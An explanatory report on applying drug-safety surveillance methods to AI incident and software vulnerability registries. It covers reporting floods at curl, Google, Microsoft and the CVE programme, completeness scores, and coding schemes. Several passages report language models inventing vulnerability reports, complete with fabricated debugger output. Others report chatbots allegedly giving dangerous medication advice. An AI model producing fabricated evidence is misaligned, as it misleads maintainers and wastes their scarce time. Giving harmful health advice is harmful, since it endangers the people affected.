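# Keeping AI incident and vulnerability registries usable under a flood of reports: methods from drug safety surveillance

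## What do drug safety databases and AI registries collect?

An AI incident registry collects reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm. A vulnerability registry collects reports of software flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them yet. Both have relied on people to read each report as it arrives, and those readers are falling behind now that AI tools make reports easy to write. Drug safety agencies have dealt with a comparable problem for decades. They hold tens of millions of reports of suspected side effects, many of them incomplete or duplicated, and use statistics to decide which combinations of drug and symptom experts should review.

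Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines after they reach the market. Its basic data are spontaneous reports, which people submit because they suspect a link between a product and an event. A database of these reports contains only the cases that someone noticed, suspected and reported, whereas a clinical trial follows everyone enrolled, including people who experience no such event.

### From a patient to a warning

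Suppose a woman in France starts a new tablet for high blood pressure and develops jaundice ten days later. Her doctor suspects the tablet but cannot be sure. The European Medicines Agency asks people to report a suspected side effect even when they do not know whether the medicine caused it, or when the package leaflet already lists it (*Reporting suspected side effects*, 2026). The doctor reports the case to the French national agency. The woman may report it too, and the manufacturer must by law if it hears of the case. These reports go into EudraVigilance, the European Union's database. Reports of reactions that occurred in the Union then go to VigiBase, the global database that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden keeps for the World Health Organization (WHO). The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) puts the number forwarded to the WHO in 2025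 at 658,743.

Reports written in a doctor's own words are hard to count, so coders match each symptom to a term in MedDRA, an international medical dictionary, and each product to an entry in WHODrug, a drug dictionary. "Icterus" in one report and "jaundice" in another then count as the same event. VigiBase uses both dictionaries, according to *VigiBase* (2026), a profile of the database. The record also has fields for the patient's age and sex, the relevant dates, and every drug the patient was taking, but reporters leave many of them blank. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) reports that, excluding Covid-19 vaccine reports, only 54% of reports in FAERS, the main US drug database, state the patient's sex and 60% state the age.

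When the hospital later sends in the woman's liver tests, that message is a follow-up, a second report on the same case. EudraVigilance held 31.3 million reports on 17.9 million cases at the end of 2025. Duplicates, which are unlinked reports of an event that another report already describes, are more troublesome. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), they usually arise when a consumer and the drug's maker both report the same event. The two records may contain nothing to show that they belong together. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre therefore runs a program, described in its *vigiMethods*, that scores pairs of reports by how likely they are to describe the same case.

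Next, a computer screens the database at regular intervals using disproportionality analysis, which compares how often an event appears in each drug's reports with how often it would be expected based on the rest of the database. If jaundice turns up unusually often with the new tablet, the pair may become a signal, meaning information that suggests a possible new causal link and deserves assessment. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *What is a signal?* describes a signal as "essentially only a hypothesis" and notes that it typically takes more than one report to generate one.

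Someone then has to read the cases, because gallstones, hepatitis, and many older drugs that the same patients may be taking also cause jaundice. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* describes how the centre's staff and outside clinicians review the whole series of similar reports, search the literature, and weigh the evidence against the Bradford Hill criteria. These are considerations for judging cause and effect that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965, such as whether the supposed cause came first and how strong and consistent the association is. If the case for a causal link holds up, the centre sends it to national authorities, which decide what to do. Their options, according to the centre's *Communicating signals*, range from changing the information for patients to taking the drug off the market.

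The European figures for 2025 show how much the numbers narrow along this path. EudraVigilance received 1,765,581 reports on medicines already in use. Its accumulated data yielded 14,555 statistical outputs covering 2,799 substances. Staff at the European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals, and the agency's expert committee assessed 60 confirmed ones. By the end of the year, 26 of those had led to new wording in the product information and 21 were still under assessment. The counts differ in scope, so they do not form a single funnel. The 1,201 concern only centrally authorised medicines, whereas the 60 cover all medicines and include 27 that national authorities had validated. About 15% of the 60 drew on no EudraVigilance data, since signals also come from sources such as the scientific literature.

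Panajotovikj and Mestres compared four of the largest databases as they stood on 31 December 2025, removing duplicates by matching the contents of the reports:

| Database | What it covers | Reports | After removing duplicates | Largest group of reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VigiBase | Medicines and vaccines, more than 160 countries | 42.4 million | 39.5 million | Consumers (41%) |
| FAERS | Mainly medicines, reported to the FDA | 26.3 million | 20.3 million | Consumers (53%) |
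| VAERS | Vaccines, United States | 2.7 million | 2.3 million | No comparable data |
| JADER | Medicines, Japan | 0.9 million | 0.9 million | Physicians (71%) |

Adding these figures up would count many reports twice, because more than half of the reports in FAERS are also in VigiBase. Matching reports by content removed 6 million from FAERS, nearly a quarter of the total. This method discards some genuine reports and misses some copies, but the size of the drop gives a rough idea of how misleading a raw count can be. The databases also differ in who reports to them, as the last column shows. A Japanese database filled by doctors and an American one filled by patients will contain different complaints even if the drugs have exactly the same effects on people.

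On 11 March 2026 the FDA moved FAERS data into a new system, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), according to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. The FDA had been processing about 6 million reports a year across seven separate databases, and it designed AEMS to hold reports on all the products it regulates, from vaccines to pet food. Figures for FAERS up to the end of 2025 describe the old system.

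### Three kinds of AI registry

The best-known AI registries catalogue notable incidents. An AI incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm, though registries differ on which borderline events count. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare the definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which catalogues incidents and controversies around AI and algorithms, define incidents to include events that nearly caused harm or could have caused it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines incidents as events in which harm took place, and its monitor lists potential harms as hazards.

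In October 2025 the AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. A report is typically a news article, and articles about the same event share one incident number. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new incidents between May and July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1618. EudraVigilance receives 148 reports in about 45 minutes. The OECD monitor, which processes news coverage automatically, showed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in 2026. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) gives a figure of 905 entries for AIAAIC in May 2024.

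Anyone may submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, but Agarwal and Nene also found that four named people had submitted about half of its incidents. The most common sources were American and British news outlets, led by *The Guardian*. The database and AIAAIC had only six data fields in common, including the title, the date and the names of the system's developer and deployer. The shared fields did not include the cause of the failure or the severity of the harm.

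The catalogues can also count a failure that affects thousands of people as a single incident. In July 2026 Discord, a chat platform, reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake because its automated moderation misjudged harmless images. The AI Incident Database lists this as one incident. If a drug had harmed 8,000 patients, a drug database might have received thousands of reports. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether to count a failure once or many times when it recurs or affects many people. A single entry makes sense for recording the history of AI failures, but it provides only one data point for statistical analysis.

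A different kind of registry collects a stream of individual reports about a named system. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such databases from "accident catalogs" and develops its statistics only for the former. Each record is one person's account of a bad experience with a specific system, such as being turned down by a lender's algorithm despite being well qualified. Users of AI products already produce such accounts when they complain to the company that runs the product. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Much of this material stays inside companies, however, so outsiders have to look to a neighbouring field for an example of a public stream.

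The FDA's medical device reports are one such stream, and they cover all devices, not only those with AI. Each report carries a standard code for what went wrong. In openFDA data for June to October 2026, the code for incorrect or imprecise results appears 250,506 times and the one for software problems 10,231 times. Analysts can use counts like these to check whether a particular device has an unusual share of software problems. But the codes do not always identify what went wrong. More than 17,000 entries have a code for insufficient information about the problem, and about 13,000 more have a code meaning that no suitable term existed.

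CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public list of known software flaws, with more than 300,000 entries. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it to a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), which is often the company that makes the software. The CNA checks the claim and assigns an identifier. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US government's standards institute, then adds data such as a severity score and a list of affected products. An entry describes a defect but does not record how many people it has hurt. Engineers can usually test for a software flaw, unlike a drug's side effect. If the flaw reproduces on a second machine, one report is enough, and more reports of the same flaw only add work.

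Disproportionality analysis works best on the streams of individual reports, mainly because it needs large numbers. The method compares the share of one product's reports that mention a given event with the same share for other products, and a share based on few reports is unstable. If a catalogue lists eight incidents for a product and two involve leaked data, one more leak raises the share from 25% to 33%. Panajotovikj and Mestres disregard any drug-event pair with fewer than five reports. In a catalogue that grows by some fifty incidents a month, most pairings of an AI product with a type of harm would probably fall short of that threshold. The method also needs each report to describe one person's experience and to use the same codes. For medicines, lecture slides by Caduff-Janosa of the Uppsala centre recommend assessing individual reports and case series in a small database, and having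 a computer search for disproportions first in a large one. By that standard, the AI Incident Database is small and is best used by reading its entries.

### Why a count is neither a rate nor proof of cause

Even a large number of good reports cannot show how often harm happens. Calculating a rate also requires an exposure denominator, a measure of how much people use the product. For example, suppose users have submitted 900 reports of dangerous medication advice about a chatbot with 300 million users, and 90 about a chatbot with 3 million. The first has 3 reports per million users and the second has 30, so the second looks ten times worse despite having a tenth as many reports.

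These are still only rates of reporting, which can differ from rates of harm. Dai and colleagues split the remaining uncertainty into how likely a person who suffered harm is to report it and how likely a report is to reflect real harm. If the second chatbot has a "report" button under every answer and the first has none, the tenfold gap may mean very little. The FDA tells users of AEMS that they cannot estimate from its reports how often an event occurs, and an older FDA page lists publicity and time on the market among the factors that influence whether people report.

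News-based catalogues have this problem in a stronger form, because an editor's choice of what to search for can change the counts. At least fifteen of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that reports of fake election videos there prompted a deliberate search of past local press coverage, and he warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The same caution applies to trends. Booth (2026), writing in *TIME*, used the database to report a 50% yearly rise in reported incidents from 2022 to 2024. More harm, wider use of AI or more journalists covering the subject would each produce such a rise. The OECD notes on its monitor that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The trend can therefore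 rise or fall depending on the denominator, and the volume of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used.

A report that blames a medicine for an event does not establish that the medicine caused it. The FDA notes that the reports are unverified and that the patient's illness or another drug may explain the event. According to FDA training slides on FAERS, the database works well for events that are otherwise rare, and badly for events that are common anyway or that the treated disease can itself produce. Reports about chatbots have the same problem. The AI Incident Database's 148 new incidents include a group of eleven on chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks, and at least seven of the titles name ChatGPT. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis, much as people take antidepressants because they are depressed, and a product with very many users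 will appear in the histories of many people who come to harm. ChatGPT may well have caused some of these cases, but finding out requires someone to read the conversation logs.

For some systems, the denominator can be known. Dai and colleagues assume that a registry knows the make-up of the population that could have reported, which for a mortgage lender is the list of applicants. A general-purpose chatbot has no such list. Its maker may publish a total number of users, but the denominator for dangerous medication advice is the number of conversations about medication, which outsiders cannot count.

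## What happens to a registry when AI makes reports cheap to write?

Drug safety agencies developed their methods when every report took effort to write. A doctor who fills in a form about jaundice has usually seen a patient with jaundice. AI tools can now produce a long, detailed report in seconds, whether or not anything happened. The best evidence of the effects comes from software vulnerability reports, and the fullest account is from curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet.

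curl runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, with about thirty billion installations by the project's own estimate. Daniel Stenberg, who founded it and has led it for almost thirty years, regularly publishes figures on the vulnerability reports it receives. A security team of seven people handles them. According to Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, each report occupies three or four of the seven, for anything from 30 minutes to three hours each. One report therefore costs between 1.5 and 12 hours of work, even if it turns out to be false.

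### Invented reports and the end of curl's bounty

In April 2019 curl began paying people who reported genuine security flaws, through a bug bounty on HackerOne, a company that hosts such schemes. When Stenberg reviewed the results some years later, curl had received 477 reports, about six a month, and had confirmed 73 of them (15%) as vulnerabilities.

In 2025 the confirmed share fell below 5%. Stenberg attributed much of this to "AI slop", reports that a language model had made up. He also saw a decline in reports that were not obviously slop, and presumed that AI had misled the people who sent them. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk from October, Stenberg (2026) examined one invented report. The function it named did not exist, the crash it described did not happen, and the AI had made up the debugger session and register contents offered as proof. Genuine reports contain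 the same kind of material, so a maintainer has to search the code and try to trigger the crash before dismissing the claim.

In slides from February 2026, Stenberg estimated that 30% to 70% of submissions were slop but noted that the exact rate was hard to assess. In one week in December 2025, the team received twelve submissions through HackerOne and confirmed none of them (Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*), though good reports also came in by email.

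curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. The bounty had by then led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, but Stenberg thought that the money also tempted people to send in claims they had not checked. HackerOne's data fit that explanation only in part. Over the previous year curl's report volume had risen sharply, while volumes at Ruby, Node and Rails, open-source projects that also paid bounties, had stayed flat or dipped slightly. Something besides money must have drawn people to curl.

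The curl project also moved its reporting to GitHub, a site where developers host and discuss code, and the number of reports dropped substantially. But the team couldn't publish invalid reports or label them as slop on GitHub, so it returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without offering rewards.

### More reports, and better ones

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April, after the return, slop had stopped being a problem, although almost every report showed signs of AI use. The share of reports that were confirmed went back to about 15% or 16%. When someone asked what curl had done to cause this, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The bounty ended and AI tools improved within weeks of each other, so curl's experience is weak evidence that removing rewards gets rid of invented reports.

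The number of reports then became the main difficulty. On 14 May, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours, as many as curl used to receive in two months, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. By the end of that month the average was more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, described spending almost every working day on the reports. For each one, the team has to verify the claim and judge its importance. If the flaw is real, somebody must also write a patch, work out which version introduced the mistake, and publish an advisory.

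| Period | Reports received | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Invented reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier years of the bounty | About 6 a month | 15% | No figure | Very few |
| 2025 | About one every two days | Below 5% | No figure | 30–70% (rough estimate, February 2026) |
| Spring to autumn 2026 | About one a day or more | 15–16% (April) | 43% | Practically none |
| One AI scan, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% | 80% | None, but four were mistaken |

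In 2026, curl received far more reports of ordinary bugs than of vulnerabilities. An ordinary bug is a real mistake in the code that gives an attacker no useful opening. Roughly two in five reports described neither a bug nor a vulnerability, and a common type of these is a complaint about behaviour that curl's documentation already explains.

The last row of the table refers to OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for finding flaws in important open-source projects. curl had asked to join, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg reported that the maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining claim had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. The 11% confirmation rate is somewhat lower because curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability.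 In total, 41 of the 45 claims pointed to something worth fixing, but the team had to assess all of them to find out which.

curl can't safely stop reading reports either. In September, the same scanner led an Anthropic researcher to a flaw that could, under unlikely conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. curl rated the flaw "high", a rating it had last given in October 2023, and moved its next release two weeks earlier. By mid-November, Stenberg wrote, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

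curl refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, and Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers expected a rush of reports when they reopened on 3 August. The first arrived after half an hour, but only seven came that week, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. At the spring rate, more than thirty would have accumulated during the break. Perhaps finders had lost interest or turned to other projects. A software flaw stays in the code until someone else finds it, so a pause does little harm unless attackers find it first. Pausing a registry of harm is riskier, because a person who finds the form closed may never come back, and nobody else can report what happened to them.

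### The same strain at larger organisations

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through the bug bounty for its open-source software, including the Go programming language. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Reports sent before that date still count, and Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

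Google's complaint seems to conflict with curl's experience, since invented reports had almost vanished at curl by the spring. The reason may be that "not valid" covers more than invented reports. A bounty program can also reject a report of a real bug that has no effect on security, and 43% of curl's reports fit that description. Google was also still paying for reports, while curl was not. Google did not say how many of the invalid submissions were made up and how many described real but trivial bugs, and the two problems need different responses.

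*Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) recounts a conference talk by Joe Miller about Microsoft's report queue. Submissions had grown tenfold to around 10,000 a month. The share with nothing to fix had peaked at 42% and since fallen to 24%, and an engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported problem did not exist. At one hour each, empty reports would now take 2,400 hours a month, or about fifteen engineers working full-time. When Microsoft received a tenth as many reports, even the peak rate of 42% would have taken only 420 hours. The time lost to empty reports therefore probably rose several times over, even though their share fell.

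Reports that pass this checking often end up on the CVE list. The non-profit MITRE runs the CVE programme, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA oversees it. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported remarks by the programme's leaders at two security conferences in August. GitHub, one of more than 530 bodies that assign CVE identifiers, had already published over 7,000 of them that year, which its representative Madison Ficorilli believed was an annual record for any such body. CISA's own response team had 360 to 400 open cases at a time, clearly more than a year earlier.

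Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads the CISA branch responsible for vulnerability response, was confident that the programme would find a way to grow, but Katie Noble, who sits on the programme's board and works for Intel, said, "I don't think it is capable of keeping up at this point." CISA is looking at automating parts of its triage, the sorting of reports by how much attention they need. The programme has also given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign identifiers to flaws that their models find in certain software. That removes one bottleneck, but every identifier creates more work downstream, including at the NVD, which has its own backlog.

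Ficorilli, like Stenberg, said that invented reports dominated the first four months of 2026 and that most reports since then have been valid. She added that the flawed ones had become so convincing and took so long to check that a maintainer may find it easier to accept a doubtful claim and "fix" it. When this happens, a registry still clears its queue, but some of its entries describe flaws that never existed.

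### Four different problems

People use the word "flood" for at least four things, and a remedy for one can do damage when applied to another.

Registries should respond to invented reports by requiring evidence that is hard to fake and quick to check. In software, this is usually a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw on the maintainer's own machine. GitHub now requires a working demonstration with each bounty submission, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. Registries can also ban repeat offenders and stop paying for reports. Stenberg considered charging a fee for each report but decided against it, partly because it would also deter people with genuine findings.

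None of these measures reduces a flood of true reports, since those come with working reproducers. A registry that faces one needs more staff or faster tools, and must decide which reports can wait. On 26 October curl began handling low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. Stenberg acknowledged that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them. He also considered dismissing every low-severity report, but the CVE programme allows appeals, and another body could then assign the identifier anyway. Ellis, who helped build the bounty platform Bugcrowd, objects to restrictions on who may submit. He argues that wrongly rejecting a report is worse than spending an hour on a false alarm, because the flaw stays in place and a good researcher may not report again.

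Many finders may also report the same flaw, because people who run similar AI tools on the same code tend to get similar results. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May because of the duplication. These reports can all be accurate and well written, and so pass a quality check. The registry has to recognise that they describe one flaw, which is harder when an AI has worded each one differently. It can also publish the reports it has already received, so that finders can check them before writing their own.

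In the remaining case, a real person uses AI to describe something that really happened. Somebody whose insurer's algorithm turned down a claim may ask a chatbot to write the complaint in good English. A filter that rejects text because it sounds like AI would discard this complaint, and would most harm people who find formal writing difficult. It would also do little to catch invented reports. Stenberg says that all of the hundreds of vulnerability reports curl received in recent months involved AI to some extent, and that most were accurate. The main problem with such reports is their length, since many run to hundreds of lines and are repetitive. Stenberg asks reporters to open with a few sentences of their own explaining the problem and its consequences. A complaint form could ask for the same and keep the longer text as an attachment.

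### The arithmetic of a queue

Suppose a registry's staff can handle 100 reports a day. If 80 arrive each day, they keep up. If arrivals rise to 300, the backlog grows by 200 a day and reaches 6,000 after 30 days. If the staff work through reports in order, one that arrives at the end of those 30 days waits another 60.

The backlog also lasts long after the flood ends. Even if arrivals immediately fall back to 80 a day, the staff can work through only 20 backlogged reports a day, so they need 300 days to clear the 6,000. If 500 reports arrive in a single day, 400 are left over that evening, and the team needs 20 ordinary days to catch up. Stenberg said he dealt quickly with the 18 reports of 14 May because he did not know when the next such day would come.

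Better reports may also lower the handling rate. A maintainer can refute a report about a non-existent function by searching for its name, but may need a day to test a plausible account of how two features interact. In his October talk, Stenberg said that each issue takes hours to days of work and that higher-quality reports take longer. If the average handling time in the example doubles, the staff can handle 50 reports a day instead of 100. With arrivals still at 80 a day, they fall behind by 30 a day, or 900 a month.

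Suppose the 300 daily reports consist of 90 invented reports, 60 repeats of flaws others have reported, and 150 distinct true reports. An evidence requirement that stopped every invented report would leave 210, and merging all the repeats would then leave 150. That is still 50 a day more than the staff can handle, so the backlog would grow by 1,500 a month unless the registry added capacity or decided to leave some true reports unread. Real filters also make mistakes and take staff time to run, so the actual result would be worse.

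The people who send reports bear little of this cost. Stenberg's talk quotes an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security products, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time per finding, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The company has an interest in making raw scans look expensive, but even at three minutes per finding, review would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

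### Will the same happen to registries of AI harm?

There is little evidence that AI-written reports have flooded registries of AI harm or consumer complaint systems. The expectation that they will is inferred from vulnerability reporting. This inference is somewhat plausible, because a tool that can write a convincing account of a software flaw can write an equally convincing account of a harmful conversation with a chatbot.

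But AI has not caused a flood of submissions everywhere people can use it to write them. According to Stenberg's October talk, curl was flooded with vulnerability reports but saw nothing similar in ordinary bug reports or proposed code changes, although anyone can use AI to write those too. A confirmed vulnerability brings its finder public credit and, in many projects, money. Most harm registries offer neither, so floods there seem more likely where a report could help someone win compensation, damage a competitor or support a campaign.

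True reports of harm would multiply for different reasons than true reports of vulnerabilities. An AI tool can search curl's code and find flaws that no user has ever run into, which Stenberg says is typical of such tools, but no tool can find a harmed person by scanning a product. True reports of harm would increase if more people were harmed, or if more of those already harmed found it easy to complain. Easier complaints would be welcome, since many such events probably go unreported.

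News-based catalogues such as the AI Incident Database have some protection for now, because an invented complaint would normally have to convince a journalist first. A public form for complaints about AI products would lack that check. It would also lack curl's main defence, because nobody can run a reproducer to confirm that a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice months ago. Staff would have to ask for the conversation log, which an AI tool can fake as easily as it can write the complaint.

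## What should a registry require before it accepts a report?

A registry with a public form must decide what a report has to contain and how much of it staff should check before accepting it. Drug safety agencies ask for very little. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in the European Union in March 2026, requires four elements in a report to a regulator: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and an adverse event.

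"Identifiable" means only that the report contains enough information to show that a real person exists. An age, a sex or a set of initials is enough for the patient. A profession or an email address is enough for the reporter, who may stay anonymous as long as the company knows the person exists. A username alone is not enough. A claim that "twenty patients" had a reaction is also not enough, because it does not tie the reaction to any particular person. If one of the four elements is missing, the company should try to obtain it.

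A registry of AI harm could adapt the four elements like this:

| Drug report | AI equivalent | Enough | Not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable patient | Affected party | "My father, 71" | "Many users" |
| Identifiable reporter | Reporter | A working email address, which the registry keeps private | A username |
| Suspected medicine | System and version | The name of the app, and the model if the reporter knows it | "An AI" |
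| Adverse event | Event and date | "On 3 June it told him to double his insulin" | "It gives dangerous advice" |

An AI registry also needs the date, which is not one of the four elements of a drug report. A tablet keeps the same composition from month to month, but a company can change the model behind a chatbot overnight.

Some AI registries also accept near misses, in which nobody was harmed. Some drug regulators already require reports of medication errors caught before they reached a patient, and these reports need only the other three elements.

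Two kinds of AI report fit the scheme badly: second-hand reports and reports of harm with no identifiable victim. The European Medicines Agency treats second-hand reports as incomplete, and by that standard many entries in the AI Incident Database would be too, because they rest on news articles. They are still worth reading, but analysts should not count them together with first-hand complaints. In the second kind, a fake video of a politician may mislead thousands of voters without anyone knowing which ones. A registry can accept a named group as the affected party, as long as it marks the report so that nobody mistakes it for one person's experience.

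### Scoring completeness

A report can meet the minimum and still be of little use. If a doctor writes only that a woman of 54 took a tablet and had jaundice, a reviewer cannot tell whether the jaundice began before the tablet. Bergvall, Norén and Lindquist (2013), in *vigiGrade*, described a score that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses to measure such gaps. Each report starts at 1, and every missing item reduces the score by a fixed penalty *P*:

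*C* = (1 − *P*₁) × (1 − *P*₂) × … × (1 − *P*₁₀)

The largest penalty, 50%, is for a missing time to onset, the interval between starting the drug and the reaction, because nobody can reliably judge whether the drug caused the reaction without it. The penalty is 30% each for the reason for treatment, the outcome, and the patient's sex and age, and 10% each for the dose, the country, the reporter's occupation, the type of report and free-text comments. If the doctor leaves out the outcome and the dose, the report scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If the time to onset is also missing, the score falls to about 0.32. If a report names several suspected drugs or reactions, its score is the average over all drug-reaction pairs.

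Bergvall and colleagues called a report well documented if it scored above 0.8. Such a report can lack two of the minor items (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) but none of the others. Of the 3.3 million reports that VigiBase received between January 2007 and January 2012, 13% passed. The share was 24% for physicians and only 4% for consumers. But in Denmark and Norway, more than half of the consumer reports passed, a higher share than for physicians there. Denmark offered patients an easy-to-use online form that focused on the key facts. The countries with the highest shares also contacted reporters to ask for missing details. A registry that receives reports with little detail should therefore improve its form and its follow-up before it starts rejecting reports.

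The score also helps find technical faults. The average for American reports fell from 0.45 in 2010 to 0.30 in 2011, and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre traced the drop to a wrongly formatted field that had erased every patient's age.

*Vigi4Eudra-score* (Christ, Dubrall and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to EudraVigilance and scored about 15,000 reports in four sets, with average scores between 0.41 and 0.59. The same group had found earlier that reports in which assessors could judge the drug a possible cause scored higher than reports they could not assess. They suggest using the score to decide which reports assessors should evaluate first.

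For AI harm, the weights would have to change. Omitting the system's output could carry the 50% penalty, since a reviewer can rarely judge a complaint about a chatbot without it. Omitting the exact date, the model version, the purpose of the conversation or the outcome could carry a 30% penalty each. Suppose a user names the app and describes the bad advice and its outcome, but leaves out the conversation and the model version. The report scores 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Attaching the conversation would raise the score to 0.7, so staff who have time for only one follow-up question should ask for the conversation.

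A completeness score measures how much information a report contains, not whether it is true. Bergvall and colleagues' score gives credit for a stated time to onset even when that timing makes the drug an unlikely cause. An invented report can get a perfect score of 1 if an AI tool fills in every field. Registries can ask for more information when a score is low, but they should not take a high score as evidence that the report is true.

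### Giving the same event the same name

Staff cannot count even complete reports until they have coded them. MedDRA, the dictionary that drug agencies use for symptoms, arranges its terms in five levels. According to *Adverse events affecting recovery from seasonal influenza vaccination in the hypertensive population*, version 26.1 had 87,592 terms at the most detailed level. These fall under 26,180 preferred terms, then 1,855 high-level terms, 354 groups, and 27 broad classes. The influenza researchers switched from preferred terms to high-level terms because the preferred terms divided related complaints too finely.

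The same would happen with AI complaints. Suppose a registry receives twelve complaints about a chatbot giving wrong doses, three each for insulin, blood thinners, painkillers and antidepressants. If each medicine has its own code, no code reaches the minimum of five reports that Panajotovikj and Mestres apply, but a shared parent code for dangerous dosing advice would include all twelve. WHODrug allows similar grouping for products by linking brand names to active ingredients, so reports about Tylenol and Panadol both count as reports about paracetamol.

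AI registries have several classification schemes, which were designed for different purposes. The table applies them to a case in which a chatbot tells a man with diabetes to take ten times his usual insulin dose and he ends up in hospital.

| Scheme | What it classifies | The insulin case |
|---|---|---|
| AI Harm Framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Harm: tangible or intangible, actual or possible, and its type | Tangible, actual, physical health |
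| Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) | The system's goal, its technology and the technical cause of failure, with labels marked "known" or "potential" | Answering questions; language model; cause unclear until someone investigates |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Who or what caused the harm, whether on purpose, and when | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Seven areas of risk with 24 subdivisions | False information, or a failure of the system |
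| OECD definition | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, or property, communities and the environment | Harm to health |

Sidhu and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database hosts the CSET, GMF and MIT classification schemes, but that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. They see an advantage in having several schemes, since a cause and a harm are different things to record. But a scheme that covers only part of a database is of little use for counting, because an analyst cannot tell whether a category is rare or whether coders have not reached the reports that belong in it.

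CSET's scheme suits an intake form best because people generally know what harm they suffered. The GMF scheme requires a technical cause, which neither the user nor the registry is likely to know at that stage. Schemes based on technology also become less useful as technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme designed before transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, would now classify most incidents as "other".

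The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework uses the OECD definition in the table and is meant as a benchmark across countries. Its four categories of harm could help registries exchange data, but they are too broad for detecting a new problem. For example, "harm to health" would cover both the insulin case and a warehouse robot that breaks someone's arm.

None of these schemes has anything like MedDRA's lower levels, which contain thousands of specific terms for what went wrong. An AI registry would have to develop such terms from the complaints it receives. It should also keep each reporter's original words, as the European Medicines Agency requires for medicines, so that coders can recode old reports when the categories change.

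### Can a language model do the coding?

Human coders do not always agree either. In the influenza study, two trained coders reached a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.85. If two people would agree on 40% of reports by chance, a kappa of 0.85 means that they agree on 91%.

In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 1,841 reports about medical devices that use AI. They gave the model the text of each report and the FDA's coding instructions, but hid the manufacturer's codes. The model had to classify each event as a death, an injury or a malfunction, and describe the product problem using a list of 487 codes. Its event classification differed from the manufacturer's in 119 reports (6%), and its product problem codes differed far more often.

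Four people then judged a random sample of 89 reports in which the model and the manufacturer had disagreed on at least one code. Leaving out ties, they preferred the model's choice 88% of the time for the type of event and 74% for the product problem. They agreed with one another 81% of the time on the type of event and 76% on the product problem. These figures are not accuracy rates, because they cover only disputed reports, but they suggest that the model codes at least as well as the manufacturers. Newer models probably do better. The modest agreement among the judges means that many reports have no single correct code.

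Changing the coder can change what the data seem to show. Under the manufacturers' codes, the second most common problem was poor image quality, which sounds like a software fault, but under the model's codes it was a defective component. Most of the difference came from a single ultrasound system, whose faulty probes produced the bad images. A registry that replaces its human coders with a model should also recode its old reports, because analysts may otherwise mistake the change of coder for a change in the products.

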